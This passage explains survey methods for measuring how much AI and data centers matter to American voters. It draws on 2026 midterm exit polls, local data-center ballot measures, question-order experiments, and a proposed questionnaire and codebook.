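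Nobody appears to have tested which survey answers predict donations to AI causes. The study of abortion campaigning that Howe and Krosnick describe points to personal importance combined with a sense of threat, and the gun surveys suggest that belonging to an organisation also matters. A pollster could compare these measures by recording them all before offering the bonus. If 10 percent of very worried people and 5 percent of everyone else gave to the AI group, the pollster would need about 430 very worried people and 430 others to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

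People who name AI unprompted are much rarer, and a survey of 1,500 people might include only 15. But if they are as committed as Owen and half of them give, even 15 would almost certainly be enough to show that commitment.

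## Testing the measures against votes

An election is a harder test of salience than a $2 survey bonus, because voters must weigh AI against party loyalty and every other issue in a single vote. A good measure would identify in advance the people whose votes the issue would change. Nobody appears to have tested a measure of AI's salience this way, but the November 2026 midterms produced exit polls, more than 40 local votes on data centers and a dispute over how much AI contributed to the Democrats' landslide.

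### What a proper test needs

The pollster has to measure salience before the election, because someone who has just voted for a candidate who attacked data centers may decide afterwards that data centers mattered to her. The pollster also has to ask where people think the candidates stand. After the election, she interviews the same people again and asks how they voted. American election records show whether someone voted but not for whom, so she can check turnout but has to trust people about their choice. She then compares people who belong to the same party. One way to combine these pieces is

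$$\Pr(V_i=1) = \alpha + \beta P_i + \mu M_i + \gamma D_i + \delta M_i D_i$$

$V_i$ is 1 if person $i$ votes for candidate A, and $P_i$ is the person's party. $M_i$ is the person's score on the salience measure, from 0 to 1. $D_i$ is how many points closer A's apparent position on AI is to the person's own than B's is. $\alpha$ is the constant, and $\mu$ captures any other way high scorers differ, such as being younger.

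If $\delta$ is zero, the measure is useless for finding AI voters, however many people score high on it. Suppose instead that $\gamma$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.04. Owen, who votes on AI, scores 1 and sees candidate A as 6 points closer to him. AI then raises his chance of voting for A by 6 × (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. Marta sees the same difference but scores 0.1, so AI raises her chance by only about 8 percentage points.

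### Why studies of importance disagree

Political scientists have run similar tests on other issues, usually with personal importance as the measure. In *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation* (1988), Jon Krosnick found that people's opinions on a policy better predicted their choice of candidate in American presidential elections when they considered the policy important. In *More Important, but for What Exactly?* (2020), Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison found that importance made almost no such difference. Their evidence included the conjoint experiment that Hanretty and colleagues cite.

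Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what voters know. Krosnick also found that people who cared about a policy saw larger differences between the candidates on it. In a real campaign, Owen looks up where the candidates stand on AI and Marta doesn't, so AI can affect his vote but not hers. A conjoint experiment shows both of them the candidates' positions, so AI can affect Marta's choice too.

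Reverse causation could also inflate election survey results. People may call an issue important because a candidate they already like keeps talking about it. Random assignment rules this out in an experiment, since an invented candidate can't have persuaded anyone beforehand.

Both kinds of study also need large samples. When a study compares an opinion's effect in two equal halves of its sample, the margin of error for the difference is twice as wide as for the effect in the whole sample. The study would therefore need about four times as many people to detect a difference between the halves as to detect an overall effect of the same size. Smaller studies could easily disagree by chance.

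It is safest for pollsters not to treat "very important to me" as a measure of AI's issue weight. The answer may still help predict who will find out what the candidates think about AI.

### Parties that looked alike on AI

An issue can't affect a voter's choice between candidates who look the same on it. In Wlezien's model, AI affects the choice only through the difference between the two candidates' distances from the voter. If both candidates are 6 points away from Owen, that difference is zero, so AI won't affect his choice even if it's the only political issue he cares about.

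In July, four months before the election, Ipsos asked Americans which party had the better approach to each of 13 issues. On AI, 52 percent answered "don't know". The share was no higher than 29 percent on any other issue. The parties were practically tied on AI, with 17 percent choosing the Democrats and 18 percent the Republicans.

| Issue, July 2026 | Democrats who preferred their own party | Republicans who preferred their own party | All adults who didn't know |
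|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 77% | 84% | 21% |
| US economy | 74% | 76% | 27% |
| Corruption | 68% | 70% | 29% |
| AI | 43% | 44% | 52% |

Even people who back their party on nearly everything were often unsure about AI. In the same month, 51 percent of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Agreeing with neither party is slightly different from being unsure, because someone can reject both parties' policies and still find one less bad. Both questions were about national parties, but a candidate in a particular district may have taken a clearer position.

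Democratic and Republican voters also differed little in how much they worried about AI. Daniller and colleagues report that 49 percent of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, but the gap was smaller than for the cost of food, housing or health care. A larger gap may be developing over AI's environmental impact. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that the share of Americans highly concerned about this impact rose from 41 to 53 percent in a year, and that Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

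Candidates in both parties became more negative about data centers. A Washington Post analysis, described by Brookings, found that candidates' online posts about data centers went from mostly positive in 2024 to strongly negative in 2026. Republicans' posts were more negative than Democrats'. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that two governors seeking re-election grew more sceptical of data centers as the election approached. Greg Abbott, a Republican, lost in Texas, and Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, won in Pennsylvania.

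By November, some voters did see a difference between the parties on AI data centers. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. Hart Research conducted the poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result. The advantage may also have had little to do with data centers. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit poll preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration.

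### What voters said on election day

About four in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll, a survey for the Associated Press, called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). That leaves about three in ten for everything else, including AI.

Yet in NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of respondents said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects this result and several others that look hard to reconcile. The last row of the table comes from Mills.

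| Survey | What voters judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote | 57% a lot or some |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers as a factor in their vote | 56% crucial or major |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | First, whether those positions had any influence at all | 33% influenced |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers as a factor in their vote | About 25% crucial |
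| TrueDot, whole sample | Most important issue in their vote | 3% data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% AI |

NBC's question works like a concern scale, because people could call every issue a major factor. Ninety percent gave that rating to government corruption, 89 percent to the cost of living, 74 percent to the war in Iran and 73 percent to immigration enforcement. With the figure for AI and data centers, the five percentages add up to 382, so the average voter called almost four of the five issues major factors. Like the Times/Siena category, NBC's question combined AI with data centers.

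The most useful evidence in the table is TrueDot's experiment, which surveyed 1,952 registered voters shortly before the election and randomly split them into two halves. One half had to say how much data centers had influenced their vote. The other half could first say that data centers had not influenced it at all, and the share reporting an influence was 24 points lower in that half. With about 976 voters in each half, the margin of error for that gap is roughly 4 points before weighting, so the gap isn't due to chance. OpenAI paid for the survey and presumably preferred the lower figure, but the comparison is hard to dismiss because the split was random.

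If NBC's wording inflated its result in the same proportion, the 56 percent would fall to about 32 percent. Even that would include people for whom data centers only confirmed a choice they had already made. A lifelong Democrat, for example, could truthfully say that data centers influenced her even if she would have voted the same way without them.

Cygnal is a Republican polling firm, and its 1 percent figure is in line with the answers to open questions that other pollsters asked before the election. But Mills reports that when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Almost nobody chose a candidate because of AI, but many people wanted the winners to regulate it, which is the pattern Marta's answers would produce.

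### Ohio's data-center opponents

Data centers may have influenced votes in the Ohio Senate race. The Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points. The CBS News (2026) exit poll found that people who opposed building data centers in their community voted for Brown.

However, a candidate who wins a state will usually also win among any group that includes most of its voters. Suppose Brown beat Husted by 52 percent to 47, and three-quarters of Ohio's voters opposed a local data center. If those opponents had split evenly, Brown would have needed about 60 percent of everyone else, including the people who welcomed data centers, to get that result. It would therefore have been much more surprising for him to lose among the opponents than to win.

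Party also affects both how people vote and what they think of data centers. Lundry reports that 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans in CBS's national exit poll opposed a data center in their community. The table applies those figures to 1,000 invented voters: 350 Democrats, 300 independents and 350 Republicans. In this example, data centers affect nobody's vote. Within each group, opponents vote Democratic at the same rate as everyone else: 95 percent for Democrats, 60 percent for independents and 5 percent for Republicans.

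| Party | Oppose a local data center | Of these, vote Democratic | Don't oppose one | Of these, vote Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 305 | 290 | 45 | 43 |
| Independents | 234 | 140 | 66 | 40 |
| Republicans | 217 | 11 | 133 | 7 |
| Total | 756 | 441 (58%) | 244 | 90 (37%) |

Data-center opponents favour the Democrat by a wide margin and everyone else favours the Republican, although data centers changed no votes. An exit poll that reported only the bottom row would seem to show a 21-point effect.

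Holding party constant would remove this illusion, but other explanations would remain. CBS also found that Brown led by a wide margin among people who rated the economy badly. A voter struggling with her electricity bill might blame both data centers and the Republicans, and would have voted for Brown even if he had never mentioned data centers. Some people who already supported Brown may also have turned against data centers because he did.

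The national results suggest that opposition to data centers was seldom enough to overcome party loyalty. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of local data centers backed Democrats. But most Republicans opposed data centers too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Many may have cared more about other issues, or seen no difference between the candidates on data centers.

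In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), however, four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts suggest that Republicans' links to an unpopular AI industry may have contributed to the party's losses. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed a local data center.

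Opposition in the August survey was 11 points lower than in CBS's November exit poll among Democrats and independents, and 10 points lower among Republicans. The gap between the parties was therefore almost the same, at 24 points in August and 25 in November. If the campaign had turned data centers into a partisan issue, the gap should have widened. This is only a rough check because the two surveys covered different populations. Neither survey followed the same people over time, so neither can show whether the issue changed anyone's vote.

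### Ballots with only data centers on them

Local ballot measures avoid most of these problems. They carry no party labels, and a voter who dislikes data centers can vote against one without compromising on immigration or taxes.

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counts 27 successful restrictions and 13 failed measures that favoured data centers. In the one exception, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Lundry counts 47 measures, including the Harwood one. Voters passed 33 restrictions and rejected all 13 measures that would have allowed or supported a data center. The counts differ most obviously in Maine, where Lundry found seven moratoriums and Bonatesta lists three.

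Across all 47 measures, about 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes went to the side that wanted to restrict data centers. The average varied with the ballot question.

| Type of measure, in Lundry | Number | Average for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on having data centers locally | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
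| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, which required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87 percent.

These results also show how far voters will depart from their party when they vote on a single issue. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn four decisions to rezone land for data centers, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. If 60 percent of those voters were Republicans, at least two-thirds of the Republicans must have voted to overturn the rezonings, even if everyone else did too. Many of those Republicans may have voted for Husted on the same day. Mills quotes Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, who saw little difference between Democrats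 and Republicans in places that passed such restrictions.

The results show much less about AI risk. TrueDot asked people what worried them about data centers, and 23 percent chose higher electricity bills, compared with 15 percent for harms from AI. When the Massachusetts researchers let people explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life. Community life also ranked ahead of electricity prices in the polling that the Salata Institute described. The main reason differs between these surveys, but it isn't AI itself in any of them.

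The towns were not typical either. Many of these measures reached the ballot because residents were already angry enough to collect signatures. The 260,000 votes would be about a quarter of 1 percent of a national electorate of 100 million.

### How well polls predicted the local votes

The best test would compare a poll with a vote on the same question in the same town. No published poll appears to allow this, so only rougher comparisons are possible.

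*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 71 percent of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centers in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. The side favouring restrictions then won all 21 of the state's local measures. It took 87 percent of the vote in Perry and about 80 percent in Wilmington and Ashville, but only 55 percent in Grove City and 53 percent in Sprigg Township. The votes in Grove City and Sprigg Township were on procedural rules, so their narrower results don't necessarily mean that the poll exaggerated opposition to data centers.

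In New Jersey, a Stockton University poll had found people split 40 to 40 percent on data centers in the country as a whole, while 52 percent opposed them in the state and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. The state's one ballot measure, an advisory proposal in support of a data center, failed. A landslide against a data center in one town is therefore weak evidence of what its residents want Congress to do, even about data centers.

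National exit polls by NBC and CBS both found that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community, close to the 73 percent in the combined local vote. The two polls may not be independent, because American networks have long pooled their exit-poll interviews. The match with the ballot measures could also be a coincidence, because the measures covered only a few dozen places.

Still, these results are good evidence that people did not invent their opposition to please a pollster. If a third of the opponents in polls had no real opinion, the side favoring restrictions should have struggled in at least a few of the towns where the ballot named a data center. It won all 38 of those votes, with an average of 76 percent of the vote. Prompted opposition predicted votes on data centers alone well, but it was poor at predicting whether a Republican would abandon the party's candidate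 for Congress.

### The dispute over the midterms

Before the election, groups backed by the AI industry argued that people didn't dislike AI enough to change their votes, and accused safety groups of preparing to take credit for other people's victories. Safety groups pointed to their advertising and to small minorities of voters who care intensely about AI. Hashim and colleagues thought the truth was somewhere in between. After the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

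Campaigns clearly believed the issue could help them. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. The Democrats' congressional campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its public guidance to outside groups for almost half of the key battleground races. In Pennsylvania, the Democrat Paige Cognetti compared data centers to companies that had "taken what they wanted" from the state in the past, according to *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026). Republicans used the issue too, and a super PAC backed by Donald Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centers.

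An advertisement is better evidence of a campaign's beliefs than a press release, because the campaign could have spent the same money on another advertisement about prices. But campaigns can be wrong, and they copy each other. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that just before the election, operatives in both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly, and that some candidates had begun to drop them. Most of these advertisements were also about buildings, tax breaks and electricity bills. A rare exception in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

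The results of individual races are weak evidence for either side. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard-line stances on data centers. But Democrats also won in many other places where Republicans had expected to be safe, so listing the winners who attacked data centers proves little without also counting the losers who did. The industry-backed network Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered on election day, in South Carolina, while safety groups did well. But one defeat in a Democratic landslide is almost no evidence about AI, and any group that mainly backed Democrats would have done well.

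Reason also cites an analysis that found that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. The pattern could also arise if Democrats in difficult districts chose the issue because it appeals to Republicans. For example, the advertisements might raise such a candidate from 44 percent to 46, while a Democrat in an easier district gets 53 percent without them. The advertisements would then look harmful even though they added 2 points. A fairer analysis would compare each candidate's result with the result predicted from the district's past votes.

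The argument about small minorities is easier to check. For data centers to have overcome a five-point margin, at least 2.5 percent of Ohio's voters must have switched from Husted to Brown. If 3 percent considered data centers their most important issue, as in TrueDot's national survey, about five in six of them must have switched. That is unlikely, because opposition to data centers was stronger among Democrats. A minority that size could more easily have decided a race with a half-point margin.

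A weaker influence on many voters could matter more. In TrueDot's second group, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote. If data centers led one in 13 of them to switch from Husted to Brown, that would be enough to account for Brown's margin. No published survey can show whether this happened.

Comparing precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes, could narrow the range. Suppose the Democratic share rose from 40 percent in 2022 to 49 percent in precincts near a proposed data center, and from 40 to 47 percent in similar precincts elsewhere. The extra 2 points would be an estimate of the local dispute's effect. The estimate could still be wrong if electricity bills had also risen most in the precincts near the proposed data center. As of early December, nobody appears to have published such a comparison, or a survey that measured how much AI mattered to people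 before the election and then asked them how they had voted.

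## Combining the measures in one survey

A pollster could fill that gap by measuring salience in several ways before an election and interviewing the same people afterwards. The order of the questions needs the most care, because once the survey has mentioned AI, the pollster can no longer find out who would have thought of it unprompted.

### What happens when a survey mentions AI early

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* explains that people are much more likely to mention a topic in their own words if earlier closed questions raised it. Because so few people name AI unprompted, even a small effect of this kind would be larger than the true figure. If 1 percent of people would name AI unprompted, and an earlier question leads one in 30 of the others to name it too, the poll will report about 4 percent.

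Earlier questions can also change answers on closed scales. In a December 2008 Pew experiment, 88 percent of Americans who had just rated President George W. Bush's performance said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78 percent of those who had not.

Question order seems to affect opinions on climate change less. Chen, MacInnis and colleagues (2021), in *Public opinion on climate change in the USA*, ran 58 question-order experiments in telephone surveys between 2012 and 2018. Order made a statistically significant difference in 14 of them, with an average shift of 6 percentage points. Many of the 14 may be due to chance, because only two or three results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A 6-point shift would hardly matter for AI safety standards that have 86 percent support, but it would be several times the share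 of people who name AI as their top issue.

Mentioning a danger early in a survey may affect its rating more if the danger is unfamiliar. In *Survey instructions bias perceptions of environmental health risks*, 800 people received instructions that highlighted electromagnetic fields, carbon monoxide or no particular hazard. Highlighting electromagnetic fields, the less familiar hazard, made people rate them as riskier. Highlighting carbon monoxide didn't change its own rating but lowered the ratings of other hazards. Losing a job to AI is probably more like carbon monoxide in this respect, and losing control of AI is probably more like electromagnetic fields.

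Lundgren and Tallberg tested order effects within a survey about AI by showing people proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. The preference for safety was about the same wherever an area appeared in the order. The effect of government rather than industry control was 3 to 4 points higher for areas that people saw second or third, a shift about as large as the average effect. No published experiment appears to have tested how mentioning AI before an open question about issues affects the answers.

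The invitation can also reveal the survey's subject. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) began a survey by telling people it was about policies to address concerns about AI. That suited a survey meant to present arguments for and against each policy. In a survey about salience, the same introduction would bias answers to open-ended questions, and people bored by AI might quit. "A survey about the election" would be a better description.

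### A model questionnaire

The sample wording below is for an American poll before a congressional election.

| Item | Sample wording | What to vary at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free answer | "What one issue matters most to you in deciding how to vote for Congress?" Then: "What about that issue matters to you?" | A tenth of the sample answers item 4 first |
| 2. List | "Which of these matters most to your vote?" Prices, jobs, health care, immigration, crime, democracy, taxes, AI, data centers, something else | Order of the issues, with "something else" last |
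| 3. Personal importance | "How important is each of these to you personally?" Prices, health care, immigration, AI. Then: "How often have you thought about each one in the past month?" | Order of the issues |
| 4. Concern | "How concerned, if at all, are you that AI will reduce the number of jobs?" Then the same question about data centers raising electricity bills, people using AI to cause serious harm, and AI escaping human control | Order of the dangers; half see a question about extinction instead of escaping control |
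| 5. Regulation | "Would you favor or oppose requiring independent safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI model?" | Half also read "if this cost your household $10 a month" |
| 6. Candidate choice | "Which of these two candidates would you vote for?" Three pairs, showing party and positions on prices, immigration and AI safety tests | The candidates' features; half see the pairs straight after item 2 |
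| 7. Action | A real petition for safety tests, or a bonus to keep or donate | For the petition, half say whether they would sign and half can sign |

The open-ended question comes first because every later item mentions AI. Its wording ties the issue to the respondent's own vote. The British Election Study instead asks for the most important issue facing the country, according to *Large Language Model Hacking (2025)*. The survey for *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach (2026)* asked for an issue that mattered to people personally, which might not affect how they vote.

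A pollster who also wants to forecast the election should ask early which of the real candidates respondents would vote for. The Journalist's Resource advises starting with that question, but asking it right after the open-ended question is a reasonable compromise because the survey has not yet mentioned AI.

The list comes next because it names AI without describing any danger. As in Schuman and Scott's experiment, some people who would not have named AI themselves will still choose it from the list. Lists can also raise the figures for common answers. After the 2008 presidential election, 35 percent of people who answered Pew's open-ended question said the economy had mattered most to their vote, but 58 percent chose it from a list of five issues. People who name AI in item 1 and choose it in item 2 are the most likely to belong to the issue public.

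The personal importance question comes before the concern question because reading about rogue AI might make people call AI more important. The question about how often people think of each issue comes from the hazard study, where how often people thought about a hazard predicted their choices in a hypothetical budget better than any other measure of perceived risk, including how severe they thought the consequences would be. That result was exploratory, but testing it on AI would take only one more question.

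The pollster may want to define AI before item 3. Pew Research Center (2025) described AI as designed to learn tasks that humans do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Using this definition makes the results easier to compare with Pew's, but its examples sound harmless and might lower concern.

Each concern question covers one danger, so nobody has to give a single answer about both AI and data centers. To allow comparisons with YouGov's earlier results, the pollster could use YouGov's wording for the extinction question, which asks about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds (2024)* used the same wording. The question about AI escaping human control also covers people who fear that but don't expect extinction.

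The regulation question needs a specific cost. In January 2003, 68 percent of Americans told Pew they favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43 percent did when Pew mentioned thousands of possible American casualties. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found no significant change in support in any of nine experiments when they warned people that climate policies would raise prices. That warning didn't include an amount, and some people may have already assumed the policies would cost them money. Nobody knows what AI safety tests would cost a household, so the $10 figure is hypothetical. A larger survey could try several amounts.

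The candidate pairs follow the regulation question because the pollster needs each person's own view of safety tests to know which candidate is closer to it. If the pairs came first, a Democrat who had just read that a Democratic candidate supports the tests might adopt that position. But by the time people reach the pairs, they have been thinking about AI for several minutes and may give it more weight than they would in an election, so half the sample should see the pairs earlier. If AI affects that half's choices much less, the earlier placement is probably the better guide to an election.

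The petition or donation comes after the other questions because people who have just signed or donated might exaggerate their concern to match what they did. The pollster can then ask for permission to look up voting records. Asking for a name and address sooner would make the survey feel less anonymous.

Comparing the tenth of the sample that answers item 4 first with the rest would supply the missing experiment on question order. With a sample of 10,000, it would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 1 percent to slightly over 2 percent in the share of people who mention AI in their open-ended answers. The pollster could not use the open-ended answers of people who saw item 4 first to identify the issue public, so the survey would identify a tenth fewer of its members.

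### A codebook for the free answers

An answer can receive more than one of these codes. All the examples are invented.

| Code | Include | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | "Robots replacing us at the plant" | "Layoffs", with no mention of technology |
| Data centers | "The data center they want to build here" | "My electric bill", with no mention of data centers |
| Misuse | "Scammers using AI to copy my voice" | "Scammers", with no mention of AI |
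| Loss of control | "Computers taking over" | "Nobody is regulating AI", which belongs in the next row |
| Other or unspecified AI | "AI", "AI in schools" | "Kids on their phones all day" |

To separate misuse from loss of control, coders should ask who chose the harm. An answer is about misuse if a person chose the harm, and about loss of control if an AI system acted against its users' wishes. "AI weapons" could mean either, so the codebook needs a rule for it before coding starts. One option is to count it as misuse unless the respondent mentions weapons acting on their own.

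Many people will probably just write "AI". The follow-up in item 1 gives them a chance to explain, and because it goes to everyone, it doesn't single out AI.

Pollsters increasingly use language models to code open-ended survey answers. For *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) had two people independently code 300 answers. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A language model later agreed with the human codes on 89 percent of 1,200 answers.

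*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* tested its coding on a random sample of 50 answers. A check like this can miss AI almost entirely, because if 1 percent of people name AI, a sample of 50 will usually contain none of their answers. A better check would include every answer with words such as "AI", "robot" or "data center", plus a random sample of the rest. Among 10,000 answers, those with such words should be few enough for two people to read them all.

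Changing the coder can also create a false trend. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) warns that language models run by outside companies may change or disappear between surveys. The British Election Study switched from human coders to GPT-4o after its 25th survey. When a pollster changes coders, the new coder should recode some of the old answers.

### How many people to interview

If 3 percent of people belong to the issue public, 10,000 interviews yield 300 of them. Assuming a simple random sample, a result near 50 percent in that group has a margin of error of about 6 points before weighting. In AP-NORC's December 2025 poll, weighting raised the margin from 2.9 points to 4.0. A proportional increase here would raise it to nearly 8 points.

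Three percent may also be too high, because it is the share who chose AI from the Reuters/Ipsos list, and far fewer people name AI unprompted. If the issue public is only 1 percent, the same 10,000 interviews yield 100 people and a margin of error of about 10 points.

The pollster could spread the interviews over ten monthly surveys of 1,000 people. This would also show trends, but each month would yield only about 30 members of the issue public, with a margin of error of 18 points. If the survey is shared with other clients, the pollster must also make sure that none of their questions mention AI before the pollster's own questions are asked.

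Screening a panel first takes less of respondents' time than interviewing everyone in full. The pollster asks 12,500 members only the first two items, which should identify 375 people in the issue public. If four in five return for the full questionnaire, 300 remain. The pollster also gives the full questionnaire to 600 other people for comparison. If the screening takes two minutes and the full questionnaire takes 15, the survey takes about 640 hours of respondents' time, compared with 2,500 hours for 10,000 full interviews. The pollster then has to weight the national results, because members of the issue public make up a third of the full interviews but only 3 percent of the population.

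Screening is probably the best choice for studying the issue public, and monthly surveys are better for tracking its size. The second interview should repeat item 1. Some people will have named AI the first time because of that day's news, and those who name it twice are more likely to be like Owen.

A cheap opt-in panel, whose members signed up to take surveys, could make the results of either design unreliable. In Mercer's opt-in survey of 11,114 people, 10 percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Pew Research Center reports that opt-in surveys have also overestimated support for political violence because some people answer carelessly to get the reward. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 respondents pick at random from the ten options in item 2. About 100 of them will choose AI. If the issue public has 270 genuine members, more than a quarter of the people counted in it will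 have chosen AI at random.

Trap questions, such as the one about the space station, remove many of these people. In Mercer's survey, 7 percent of people said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. Dropping everyone who fell for a trap question reduced that to 1 percent.

Answers written by chatbots appear to be a smaller problem at most survey companies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 percent of 400 from another. The survey company Prolific, which has an interest in the result, funded the study. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue that other researchers have overstated the danger from AI. The difference between companies is a good reason to check a company before buying a large sample from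 it.

### Following the same people

Nobody knows when the next AI incident will happen, so the pollster should have a short questionnaire ready. The pollster could re-interview a random half of the sample within a week of the incident and the other half two months later. If more people name AI in the first half than in the second, the incident's effect has probably faded. Each interview should start with the free-answer question again, and the invitation should not mention AI.

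After the election, the pollster asks people how they voted. The pollster can check whether they voted against a voter file, a database of registered voters compiled from public records, but the file doesn't show which choice they made. In Mercer's survey, 49 percent of people agreed to give their name and address, and the researchers matched about three-quarters of those to the file, or 36 percent of the whole sample. At that rate, the pollster could check turnout for only 107 of the 300 people in the issue public. A panel that recruits by mail should match more people, because it already has its members' addresses.

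The pollster should not discard people who don't match. In Mercer's survey, 3 percent of those who refused to give their details said "yes" to almost everything, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed. Careless respondents also distort reports of past votes. Just after Donald Trump's victory in 2024, people who gave nonsensical answers to open-ended questions claimed to have preferred him by 29 points. Mercer suspects that many such people name the winner.

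Some people will also drop out, and those who stay may care more about AI. Suppose half of the 300 lose interest in AI after the first interview. If 90 percent of those who still care return but only 60 percent of the others do, the second interview will include 135 people who care and 90 who don't. The pollster would conclude that 60 percent still cared, when the true figure was 50 percent. Weighting by age or party would not fix this, so it is worth paying more to bring back reluctant people.

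The first interview can change later answers, an effect called *panel conditioning*. Pew Research Center (2021) found no evidence that repeated interviews had biased its panel's answers about party or voting, although joining the panel slightly increased voter registration. *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* compared 981 experienced respondents with 2,809 new ones and found differences only on questions that tested knowledge.

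These results are reassuring, but 15 minutes of questions about AI might have a stronger effect than a survey on mixed topics. Marta could start noticing news about AI and name it in the next interview. In the screening design, the pollster can compare the 600 other people who answered the full questionnaire with people who answered only the first two items. If the first group names AI much more often in the next interview, the questionnaire probably caused it. With only 600 people in the first group, the pollster would miss a small effect.

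### Judging a published poll

These questions apply to any poll about AI, including one that follows the design above.

1. What was the exact wording? A summary such as "voters back AI rules" may leave out a cost, a reason for concern or the word "somewhat".

2. What came before the question? The Journalist's Resource warns that surveys on a single subject are especially prone to order effects. A good pollster publishes the whole questionnaire in order. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025), for example, shows that a survey covering AI also dealt with religious radio and health.

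3. What answers could people choose? Check whether AI was on the list, whether it shared an option with data centers, and whether people could say they had no opinion.

4. Who paid for the poll, and how did they find respondents? A campaign group can run a sound poll, but it chooses which questions to ask and publish. The margin of error is also worth checking. The Future of Life Institute gave a margin of 2.2 points for its weighted survey of 2,000 people, which is what the formula gives for a simple random sample without weighting.

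5. How many people are behind a small percentage? In a poll of 1,000, a rise from 1 to 2 percent could mean ten more people. Results for subgroups are also less precise. AP-NORC's margin in December 2025 was 4.0 points for all adults but 9.1 for independents.

6. Does the headline claim that AI affects votes when the poll measured only concern or opposition? Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Marta could be one of them and still vote on grocery prices.
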